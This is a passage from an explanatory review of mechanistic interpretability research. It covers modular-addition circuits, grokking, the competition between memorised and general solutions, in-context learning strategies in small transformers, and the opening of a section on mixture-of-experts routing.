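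The theory also explains why some networks' embeddings didn't seem to form circles. Zhong and colleagues had found many such networks and suggested that they used other algorithms. McCracken and colleagues found that these networks did have circles, and that the odd shapes came from plotting a coordinate from one circle against a coordinate from another circle with a different frequency.

This is good evidence of a shared structure, but the template is very broad. The proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets applies to any neuron that follows a cosine, so it would cover almost any method based on circles. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement in different ways. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be different implementations of the template, so their theory allows for a real difference at a lower level.

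In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge even that difference. They examined the signals that enter the MLP neurons, which in a Clock should already encode the summed angle. But in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the signals for the plotted frequency formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance in both. The researchers also trained 703 networks of each type. Ordinary and fixed attention produced similar patterns, but concatenating the two embeddings, which keeps the two angles separate, produced very different ones. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

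That conclusion seems slightly too strong. Their proof rules out the Clock only if each neuron adds separate signals from a and b, but they report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also receive a signal that depends on the sum of a and b. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' tests always separated the two types of network, though gradient symmetry differed considerably on average. The evidence suggests that the two types overlap and share most of their computation, but that attention makes some difference.

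An independent analysis also finds the Pizza's weakness in a network without attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 neurons on sums modulo 23. Each neuron specialised in one of the 11 possible frequencies, largely according to its random starting values. The researchers describe the result as a majority vote. For neurons that square their input, each frequency contributes

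cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Trigonometric identities split this into a term that peaks at a + b and two half-sized terms that peak at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9, 14 therefore gets the largest boost, and 10 and 18 get smaller ones. The trained networks used ReLUs, but their accuracy stayed at 100% when He and colleagues replaced them with squaring, so the formula probably captures the main idea of how the networks work.

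### What separately trained networks share

Two networks might differ in their details and still do the same computation, so it makes sense to look for what they have in common. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for directions in which a network's activations vary a lot between inputs and also strongly affect the output. These directions form an algorithmic core if keeping only them preserves the network's accuracy and removing them reduces accuracy to about chance.

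Schiffman first trained three transformers on sequences generated by a simple random process with four states. Each transformer's 64-dimensional activations contained a three-dimensional core. The cores pointed in almost entirely different directions but carried nearly the same information. A linear model fitted to each core recovered the key numbers that describe the process.

The same method found rotations in three transformers trained on addition modulo 53. The rotations appeared at the same time as a late jump in accuracy on unseen sums. Adding 1 to a number rotated the core's activations, as we would expect if the numbers were on circles. The networks shared this general method but learned different frequencies. The test doesn't settle the dispute about the Clock and the Pizza, because adding 1 rotates the sum's angle in both.

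Even the number of parallel copies in one network can depend on how long it trains. When Schiffman continued training with weight decay, which penalises the squares of the parameters, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26, although one is enough in principle. Weight decay encourages this because four circles with a strength of ¼ can support the answer about as well as one circle with a strength of 1, but their total penalty is 4 × 1/16 = ¼ instead of 1. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the jump in accuracy, the cores stayed small.

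Language models may share structure in a similar way. In six models, from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Schiffman found cores for the task with Mary, John and the drink at the repeated name and at the last token. When Schiffman altered the first core, a linear map from it to the second predicted 77% of the change in the second. A map taken from another model predicted 60% on average. This suggests that the models use a similar overall method, but it doesn't show that they use the same circuit, or that any of them treats all prompts alike.

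### Differences between networks and between inputs

How many algorithms these networks use depends on the level of description. There are many if each set of frequencies counts as a different algorithm, two if algorithms are distinguished by the role of a − b, and one if all methods that combine approximate cosets count as the same algorithm.

None of these counts shows whether a single network uses different methods for different sums. The transition that Zhong and colleagues found is only between separately trained networks.

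The Clock formula gives each circle the same weight for every pair of numbers, whereas the Pizza formula weights each circle by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which depends on the pair. The table gives this weight for the three main frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network.

| a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
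| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Different circles dominate for different pairs, but across all pairs, each weight takes 30 values between 0.03 and 1, with gaps of at most about 0.05. This is a graded mixture of similar mechanisms, although a researcher who studied only the last three rows might think that the network switches between three. The correction that Yip and colleagues found would make the weights more even but not create a gap between them. Even a hybrid network, with both Clock and Pizza circles, would use both algorithms on almost every sum.

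## Do memorised and general solutions stay separate in one network?

A network can also answer sums from memory. If its training data include 5 + 9 = 14, it can store that answer without learning anything about addition. Looking up stored answers and following a general rule are very different mechanisms, so they are a good test of whether strategies stay separate in one network.

Small networks can learn both solutions, one after the other. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of examples from tasks such as modular arithmetic. Some networks fitted their training examples while doing no better than chance on unseen ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the unseen ones much later. The rule develops well before this late jump, called grokking, even though the jump looks like a switch from memory to a rule.

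### The general circuit forms early

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113. It soon answered the training sums correctly but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalise. The finished network placed numbers on circles with five main frequencies.

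Memorised answers have no reason to follow those five frequencies, so the researchers could separate the two solutions. They split the logits into waves and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the correct answer becomes less probable, in two ways:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the waves that track a + b at the five main frequencies. It falls as the general circuit improves.
- **Excluded loss** removes the five main frequencies and keeps everything else. The researchers measured it on training sums, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the general circuit for sums that it had memorised.

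| Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The general circuit grew throughout the middle period, although accuracy did not reflect this growth. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorising components, which had been interfering with answers to new sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive measures of a circuit's growth from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, which limits their practical use.

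### Two circuits, one set of logits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the jump with a simple model in which both circuits contribute to the same logits:

logit(answer) = w_G · G(answer) + w_M · M(answer)

G is 1 for the answer that the general circuit supports and 0 for all others, and M is defined the same way for the memorising circuit. On a training sum, both circuits support the correct answer. On a new sum, the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer. The network combines G and M in a graded mixture whose weights change during training but are the same for every input.

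The table gives the model's probability of the correct answer among 113 possible answers, using invented weights that always add up to 10.

| w_G | w_M | Training sum | Training sum without general circuit | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 99% | 96% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 99% | 78% | 10% |
| 6 | 4 | 99% | 33% | 71% |
| 8 | 2 | 99% | 6% | 96% |

The weights change in equal steps, but the top answer to the new sum changes only once, between the second and third rows. Like excluded loss, the fourth column shows the network relying increasingly on the general circuit while its training answers stay the same.

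Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, shifts the balance between memorised and general solutions. Weight decay favours efficient circuits, which produce large logits from small parameters. A general circuit does not need larger parameters to cover more examples, but a memorising circuit does, because it has to store each one.

Suppose weight decay gives a general circuit a penalty of 100 units and a memorising circuit a penalty of 0.1 units per example. The penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. The memorising circuit has the smaller penalty below that size (50 units at 500 examples) and the larger one above it (500 units at 5,000). Doubling the strength of weight decay would double both penalties, so the critical size would stay the same.

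To check how large the parameters had to be for each solution, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which could only be memorised, and others on enough correct data for the general circuit to dominate. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to produce the same logits, while the general ones did not. The parameter size needed also varied considerably with the random starting values.

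### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose its general solution. In the invented example, a network could train on 5,000 sums until it generalises, then continue on only 500 of them. Memorising would now be more efficient than the general solution, so the network should return to it. Varma and colleagues found this effect and called it ungrokking. In their networks, accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to almost zero after further training on a small enough subset. The drop came at nearly the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. The networks already answered every sum in the subset correctly, so new information cannot explain the change.

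Near the critical size, both circuits might survive. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six finished with a late and only partial improvement, which they call semi-grokking. One of the six reached 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it. If a circuit's penalty grows with the square of its weight, splitting the weight between circuits lowers the total penalty, as it did for the parallel circles in modular addition. If the penalty grows with the square root, two equally efficient circuits with weights of 5 have a total penalty of about 4.5, while a single circuit with a weight of 10 has a penalty of 3.2, so one circuit ends up with all the weight. Which case applies depends on how a circuit's output grows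 as its parameters are scaled up.

Partial accuracy also shows that the simple model is incomplete. If each circuit had the same weight for every input, the general circuit would determine the answer to all new sums or to none. An accuracy of 83% suggests that the circuits' relative strength differs between sums, even if both act on all of them.

The critical size is at best a rough guide. One semi-grokking network needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% accuracy, but ungrokked networks kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues call the concept "oversimplified". They also had no description of the memorising algorithm, so they measured it as what remained of the logits after subtracting the general circuit's contribution. That remainder could contain more than one mechanism.

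A late jump in accuracy does not by itself show that two circuits are competing. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers where circuits could compete. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed grokking to the overall size of a network's parameters and used this idea to produce it on images, language and molecules. Varma and colleagues consider that result compatible with their own account, because large initial parameters could slow the learning of a general circuit. They accept that their account is incomplete, since grokking can also occur without weight decay.

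### A handful of neurons takes over

The clearest physical separation comes from a different task. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks to multiply three of 40 input numbers, each 1 or −1, without specifying which three. Each network had 1,000 hidden neurons, but after grokking, six or eight of them were enough to reproduce its predictions on the test examples. Those neurons had been largely inactive while the network was memorising, then grew rapidly as most of the others shrank towards zero.

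The memorised and general solutions are two largely separate groups of neurons, but they dominate at different times during training. The finished network has only one working solution left.

The early solution also involved more than memory. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, its accuracy on unseen sums before grokking matched the share of those sums that it had seen with the two numbers swapped. A network that had memorised 5 + 9 could also answer 9 + 5. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was almost zero.

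### Memory for old sums and a rule for new ones?

During the long middle period of training, both circuits seem to have acted on every input, rather than the memorising circuit handling training examples and the general circuit handling new ones. The rise in excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues measured shows that the network came to use the general circuit on sums it had already memorised. The memorising circuit also acted on new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes its effect there as "noise" that hampers the general algorithm.

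In these experiments, memory and rule agree on the training sums, so the network can eventually drop its memory. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, prevented this by giving some training examples wrong answers, which a network can fit only by memorising them. They used two tasks:

- **Four-digit addition:** 40,000 training sums, of which 2,000 had a random wrong answer.
- **Two-step questions:** 6,400 training questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", of which 320 had a random answer. The model had to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen.

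Small transformers trained on data that included wrong answers learned those answers almost perfectly and still answered unseen questions correctly. They generalised before they memorised, the reverse of the order in grokking. After 4,000 training steps, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It learned the wrong answers later.

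Du and colleagues then tested whether the model skips the rule when it recalls a wrong answer. They converted the activations at each layer into a predicted first digit. One layer before the last, the prediction was the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. At the last layer, the prediction was the correct digit for about 0% of these sums and the memorised digit for about 100%. The model had apparently started to compute the true sum and then overridden it.

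The model might not use a correct digit found in its activations, so the interventions are stronger evidence. In the two-step task, the researchers erased the part of the activations that identified the intermediate person, such as Drew. This made the memorised answers substantially less likely, though the effect was smaller than on unseen questions. A model that looked up a stored answer such as "Helen" directly from the question would not have needed the information about Drew.

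The researchers also traced separate circuits for unseen examples and for memorised wrong answers, at four levels of faithfulness from 90% to 99%. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for memorised answers often contained all of the one for unseen examples. This overlap is weaker evidence than the erasure experiment, because a large circuit will contain much of any smaller one, and the memorising circuit for addition included a very large share of the model's connections.

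The overriding seems to work through small exceptions in how individual neurons respond. One neuron in the addition model was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, but the correct answer is 7564. On that sum, the neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call these exceptions "outlier heuristics".

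Patching in MLP activations from before memorisation sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers, while the model still answered unseen sums correctly. The general solution can therefore work without the exceptions, though they depend partly on it. This single dissociation fits a shared computation with late corrections for particular inputs better than a switch between two complete strategies.

These were small models with few wrong labels. The researchers repeated the layer-by-layer test on a network with half a billion parameters and found the same two stages, but they did not report the other interventions for it.

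### Separable frequencies, entangled neurons

Whether the two solutions are separate also depends on whether we look at whole neurons or at the frequencies in their weights. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. The widest networks could fit the wrong labels but did badly on new sums at that noise level. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums became almost perfect. The discarded frequencies could still reproduce much of the networks' fit to the wrong labels.

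Dividing the neurons into a general group and a memorising group worked much less well than the frequency method. Most of the rule was spread over neurons that also helped to store wrong answers, so removing whole neurons could not remove one solution without damaging the other. But the frequency method requires knowing that the rule uses frequencies, and because the neurons are nonlinear, the outputs of its two parts do not add up to the output of the original network.

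### Recitation and reasoning in language models

Researchers rarely know a language model's general rule in advance. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for directions in the weights that matter to many different texts. Changing the weights along such a direction raises the average loss steeply. The average loss is almost flat along a direction that matters to only a few texts, because the other texts are unaffected. The researchers removed the flattest directions from MLP blocks in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, without using information about which texts the model had memorised.

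| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit impaired recitation most and reasoning hardly at all, so the two depend on partly different weights. But arithmetic declined more than factual recall did, so memory and rules are not cleanly separated. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

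The gap between recitation and everything else partly results from strict scoring. A model that gets each of 50 tokens right 95% of the time will reproduce the whole passage only 8% of the time. Strict scoring can't explain all of the gap, though, because accuracy also fell to 16% on famous quotations that required only eight tokens.

Memorised texts also differ in how separate they are from the rest of what a model learns. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares passages that Pythia models memorised after many repetitions with passages they memorised after at most five. It estimates whether learning from other text moved the parameters towards or away from reproducing each passage. For often-repeated passages, learning from other text tended to move the parameters away, so the model needed the repetition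 to retain them. For rare passages, the effect was close to zero, as if the model stored them in parameter directions that learning from other text mostly didn't affect.

In grokking, a network memorises its examples long before it generalises. But in the Pythia models the two developed at roughly the same time, with much of the memorisation happening during or even before basic generalisation. By step 10,000, when a basic grammar score first levelled off, Pythia-1B already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues later suppressed memorisation by altering a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower layers.

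Developers may be able to separate memorised and general solutions more cleanly by design. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a method called Memorization Sinks, which activates a particular set of neurons for each training sequence so that the memorised content collects there and is easier to remove.

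## Does in-context learning switch between strategies or slide between them?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. For example, if a prompt pairs several made-up words with made-up translations, the model can often translate the next word by the same rule. A model could do this by recognising a pattern from its training and recalling how it continues, or by working out the pattern from the prompt alone. Small transformers do both, and they can move between the two methods either abruptly or gradually. Most of these changes happen during training, though, and there is much less evidence about whether a trained network changes its method from one prompt to the next.

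### Four ways to continue a sequence

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, introduced a test bed based on Markov chains, which are random processes where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A transition matrix lists these probabilities. The researchers generated K random chains with 10 states each and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from those chains, without labeling which chain produced each sequence. They then tested the transformers on the training chains and on new ones.

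As a smaller example of how a network could make its predictions, suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. The "alternating" chain changes state 90% of the time and the "sticky" chain 20% of the time. The network is given the sequence A B A B B A B A and has to output the probability that B comes next.

| Predictor | Method | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generaliser | Counts states: 4 of the 8 are B | (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 50% |
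| Pair generaliser | Counts what followed A: B, all 3 times | (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80% |
| Single-state memoriser | Uses the state counts to identify the chain, but both chains produce A and B equally often | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% |
| Pair memoriser | Uses the pairs to identify the chain: 6 changes and 1 repeat are about 1,000 times as likely from the alternating chain | 90% |

The generalisers add 1 to the count for each state so that they never treat an unseen event as impossible.

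On the training chains, the pair memoriser learns the most from a short sequence. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated that with 128 chains it nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states, while the pair generaliser needs about 10,000 to do comparably well. On new chains the pair memoriser does badly because it can use only the chains it has stored. Longer sequences can even make it worse, because they lead it to settle on the single closest chain, which, with 10 states, is often a poorer guess than an average of all the stored chains.

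### A blend that shifts during training

Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four predictors closely matched their networks' output. At many points in training, they chose the four weights that minimised the squared difference between the average and the network's probabilities. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from the single-state generaliser to the pair generaliser, and then, after about 1,000 training steps, slowly to the pair memoriser. The remaining error was around 0.001, rising to about 0.005 where one predictor was replacing another. When the researchers added four arbitrary predictors, these received almost no weight, so the method does not spread weight over whatever predictors it is given.

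The weights describe a network at one point in training, not how it handles any one sequence. Like the averaged fit for entity binding, they can't rule out that the network switches strategies from one sequence to the next. Switching would leave some extra error, and the error was largest during transitions, but a computation unlike any of the four predictors could have the same effect.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, went further and predicted how the weights should change. They studied three tasks: estimating the mix of colours in an urn from a series of draws, linear regression, and classification. Each needed only one memorising predictor and one generalising predictor. Their formula is

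output = σ(η) · memoriser + (1 − σ(η)) · generaliser

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity. The function σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) turns η into a weight between 0 and 1. This is Bayesian reasoning applied to strategies, where the penalty sets a prior preference for simple predictors and training supplies evidence that can overcome it. The memoriser's penalty grows with the number of training tasks because it has to store them all, much as the weight-decay penalty on a memorising circuit grows with the number of examples.

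The formula explains how a graded mixture can look like a switch. As η rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the memoriser's weight goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Most of the change happens in the middle, so a map of training conditions shows two large regions with a narrow border between them. The formula has only three adjustable constants, yet it matched the networks' predictions well, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, agreement of 0.92 for classification, and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns.

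Like the fits by Park and colleagues, this one describes behaviour and doesn't show that the network contains two separate circuits. Its weight σ(η) depends on the training conditions, not on the input. Wurgaft and colleagues also used only sequences from the training tasks for the fit.

### Two circuits that use pairs

Gibson and colleagues tested whether the four predictors correspond to different circuits in the networks. They ablated the connections between blocks one at a time, kept those that mattered, and checked that the resulting circuit still worked.

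The two single-state circuits are similar. In both, the first attention layer averages over all the states in the sequence, which gives their frequencies. The generalising circuit turns these frequencies directly into a prediction. The memorising circuit combines them with the current state and uses both MLP blocks to retrieve stored probabilities.

In both pair circuits, the first attention layer attaches a record of the previous state to each state, but the circuits differ after that. The generalising circuit is an induction head, a mechanism researchers had already found in large language models. Its second attention layer attends to positions where the recorded previous state matches the current state. In A B A B B A B A, the current state is A, and the three positions that follow an A all contain B, so the circuit predicts B.

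In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer doesn't look for matches. It averages over the whole sequence:

φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over all pairs

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The first MLP block computes λ, which gives each pair a code, and the second computes ψ, which turns the average code into a prediction. The average code, φ, is a task vector because it identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues call the circuit a task recognition head. In the small example, λ could be 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat. The average would then be 6/7, or 0.86, much closer to the alternating chain's 0.9 than to the sticky chain's 0.2.

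The researchers tested this account by patching. They saved the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then applied the first chain's transition matrix to the current state of the second sequence. In the small example, A A A A B B B B should make the network predict another B with about 80% probability. With the task vector from the alternating sequence inserted, it should predict A with about 90% probability. The experiment shows that the network represents the chain separately from the current state, and that it relies on the task vector to identify the chain.

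The circuit is more complicated than this description suggests. Gibson and colleagues traced it in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, patching still worked, but they had to include many more connections to recover the network's performance.

Task vectors also show that clusters of activations need not be separate mechanisms. In a network trained on 64 chains, the vectors gradually formed well-separated groups, one for each chain. All the groups come from one circuit that carries different information, so someone who clustered the vectors might wrongly report dozens of strategies.

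A strategy also doesn't always imply a particular circuit. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that had the task recognition circuit but could not form an induction head. When they trained it on enough chains and gave it a task vector of about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of states, it matched the pair generaliser. The same circuit can therefore memorise or generalise, and two different circuits can carry out the same generalising strategy. Comparing a network's outputs with the four predictors doesn't show which circuit produced them.

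### One abrupt change and one gradual one

All of these networks begin as single-state generalisers. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains become single-state memorisers and then drift towards pair memorising, while those trained on more jump to pair generalising. The same architecture and task can therefore produce either a gradual or an abrupt change, depending on the number of training chains.

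Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, with different random seeds. Some networks developed the induction head early, others still had not developed it after 50,000 training steps, and few fell in between. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the divide is between separately trained networks, not between inputs to one network.

The abrupt jump also has a gradual cause. An induction head needs both attention to the previous state, with strength δ, and a search for matches, with strength β. Neither is much use without the other, so the main benefit is roughly proportional to β × δ while both are small. If each strength rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the product grows by only 0.03, but if each rises from 0.9 to 1.0, it grows by 0.19. In a simplified transformer, both strengths grew steadily from the start because of slight statistical regularities in the sequences. For example, a chain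 returns to its state from two steps earlier slightly more often than chance. Performance barely changed until both strengths had built up enough, and then it improved suddenly, as in grokking.

### Why an early lead matters

Why should a difference of a few chains send a network down one path instead of the other? Gibson and colleagues explain it as a race between two circuits that contribute to the same output:

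output = θ · p_a + (1 − θ) · p_b

Here p_a and p_b are the probabilities that circuits a and b give to the correct next state, and θ is a gate between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss, −log(output). Differentiating the loss shows how strongly training pushes each quantity upwards:

- the gate θ: (p_a − p_b)/output
- circuit a: θ/output
- circuit b: (1 − θ)/output

Suppose circuit a currently gives the correct state a probability of 0.6 and circuit b gives it 0.2.

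| θ | Output | Push on θ | Push on circuit a | Push on circuit b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.66 | 0.02 |

At first both circuits receive the same push. Circuit a is ahead, so θ rises. When θ reaches 0.9, circuit b receives only a seventh of its original push and improves very slowly, even if it would eventually have been the better circuit. If the gate changes faster than the circuits, a small early lead can determine which circuit the network ends up relying on.

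This kinetic competition, as the researchers call it, predicts that changing the circuits' learning speeds should move the threshold of 94 chains. They tried two interventions:

- **Slowing the generalising circuit.** They made the network learn attention to the previous state at a tenth of the normal rate. The threshold roughly doubled.
- **Speeding up the memorising circuit.** They told the network which chain had produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold.

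The first experiment is the cleaner test because it changed only how fast the network learned, so a limit on what the network could represent can't explain the result. Telling the network which chain it is seeing speeds up memorising, but it also makes memorising easier in general. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair generalising appeared, probably because wider networks memorise faster.

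With between 94 and roughly 7,000 training chains, a network that has learned to generalise should eventually go back to memorising, because memorising gives a lower loss on those chains. The upper figure is an extrapolation from how much longer the return to memorising took as the number of chains grew. Above it, the network probably can't store the chains well enough for memorising to give the lower loss.

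The gate equation is a simplified picture of training. Gibson and colleagues use it to explain the threshold, but they don't measure θ in a trained network. The equation describes a graded mixture, since both circuits act on every sequence. The gate has the same value for every sequence, unlike the learned routers in mixture-of-experts models, which compute weights for each token.

### Rivals that share parts

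The argument that one circuit can starve another assumes that the two have separate parameters. But circuits often share parts, so training one can help the other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in two-layer transformers that label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labeled characters and then a third to classify. One of the labeled characters always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

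The networks learned two strategies. The first was ordinary in-context learning, which meant finding the matching character and copying its label. The second was a hybrid in which the network remembered which label belonged to each class, but could use that memory only to choose between the two labels in the prompt.

The researchers swapped the two labels to see which strategy dominated. In-context learning gives the swapped label, whereas the hybrid strategy gives the remembered one. The networks mostly gave the swapped label early in training and the remembered one by the end. The balance shifted gradually between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and both strategies were present throughout.

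The two strategies used almost the same second layer. The change was in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When the researchers gave networks from earlier in training the second layer from the end of training, the networks behaved much the same, except for those from the very start. The strategies therefore don't have entirely separate circuits, and disabling the second layer would damage both.

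Sharing also helped in-context learning develop. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data whose labels changed from prompt to prompt, so memorizing them was useless. The network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given a fixed second layer from a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The pair circuits in the Markov networks may interact similarly, since the induction head and the task recognition head both need attention to the previous state.

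### What changes between inputs in a finished network

None of the transitions described so far occurs while a trained network processes a prompt, but a few results on single inputs suggest that the balance between strategies can vary even when the parameters are fixed.

A network's strategy seems to depend on the length of the sequence. Park and colleagues took a network trained on 32 chains and tested it on new ones. The network's predictions first got worse as the sequence grew longer and then improved. Park and colleagues explain this as a shift from pair memorising on short sequences to single-state generalising on longer ones, with a mixture of the two in between. If they are right, the network slides between strategies within one prompt.

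The weights that Park and colleagues fitted on training chains slightly underestimated how well the networks did on new chains. This may be because the networks rely more on memory for familiar sequences. The researchers suggest that some circuit might trigger memorising in those cases, but they did not look for one.

Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them. They counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 below the pair generaliser's. This cut-off would divide the chains into two groups even if the network used memory to a continuously varying extent, so the groups may not reflect different mechanisms.

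Change is also gradual within the memorising strategy. In the example with two chains, the pair memoriser starts with equal weights on both. Its weight on the alternating chain rises to 82% after one change of state, 95% after two, and 99% after three. The ideal predictor therefore blends stored chains when it has little evidence and in effect selects one when it has more. It makes sense to call this one strategy with a changing estimate, since the procedure stays the same.

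A graded mixture fits these results better than clean switching, but the evidence is weaker than for entity binding, where researchers made the mechanisms disagree on particular prompts. Even the label-swapping test doesn't show whether the strategies mix on individual prompts. A network that followed the prompt half the time might have been evenly balanced between prompt and memory on every prompt, or it might have followed the prompt for some characters and memory for others. To find out, researchers could disable each circuit in turn in a network midway through a transition and measure the effect on each sequence separately.

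### From small transformers to language models

Some of these findings extend beyond the smallest networks. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning lasted if the prompt included the exact image being classified, rather than another drawing of the same character. This change had the same effect in 12-layer transformers. Large language models also contain induction heads and something like task vectors, although Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has found the circuit that builds the task vectors in those models.

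Park and colleagues gave Markov sequences to three versions of Llama-3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, without identifying the type of sequence. The models predicted better than a single-state generaliser but worse than a pair generaliser, and the larger models did better. A mixture of the two strategies would produce this result, but an imperfect version of pair generalising could give the same score. The researchers did not separate the models' predictions into the four strategies.

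The thresholds are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on a training set with a known number of equally complex tasks, and ordinary text has no such number. Design details matter even in small networks. The theory of induction head formation correctly predicted how formation time grows with sequence length in one kind of transformer, but it failed when the researchers used rotary position encoding, which is common in large language models.

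## Does expert routing sort inputs into separate modes?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an ordinary MLP block with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Unlike the gate between circuits in small transformers, the router is a component built into the architecture, and it makes a new choice for each token at each layer. These choices are discrete, but they don't necessarily sort inputs into a few modes.

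### How a router chooses

The router holds a list of numbers for each expert. For a token with activations x, the layer works in four steps:

1. The router multiplies x by each expert's list to get a score, zᵢ.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs.

In the form used by Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, this is

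gᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

output(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where both sums cover only the chosen experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The table follows one token through a layer with four experts and k = 2, using a single number for each expert's output instead of a long list.

| Expert | Score | Weight | What the expert would output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 3 | 2.19 |
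| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | −1 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The layer's output is 1.92. Experts 3 and 4 never run, which is why these models are cheap for their size.

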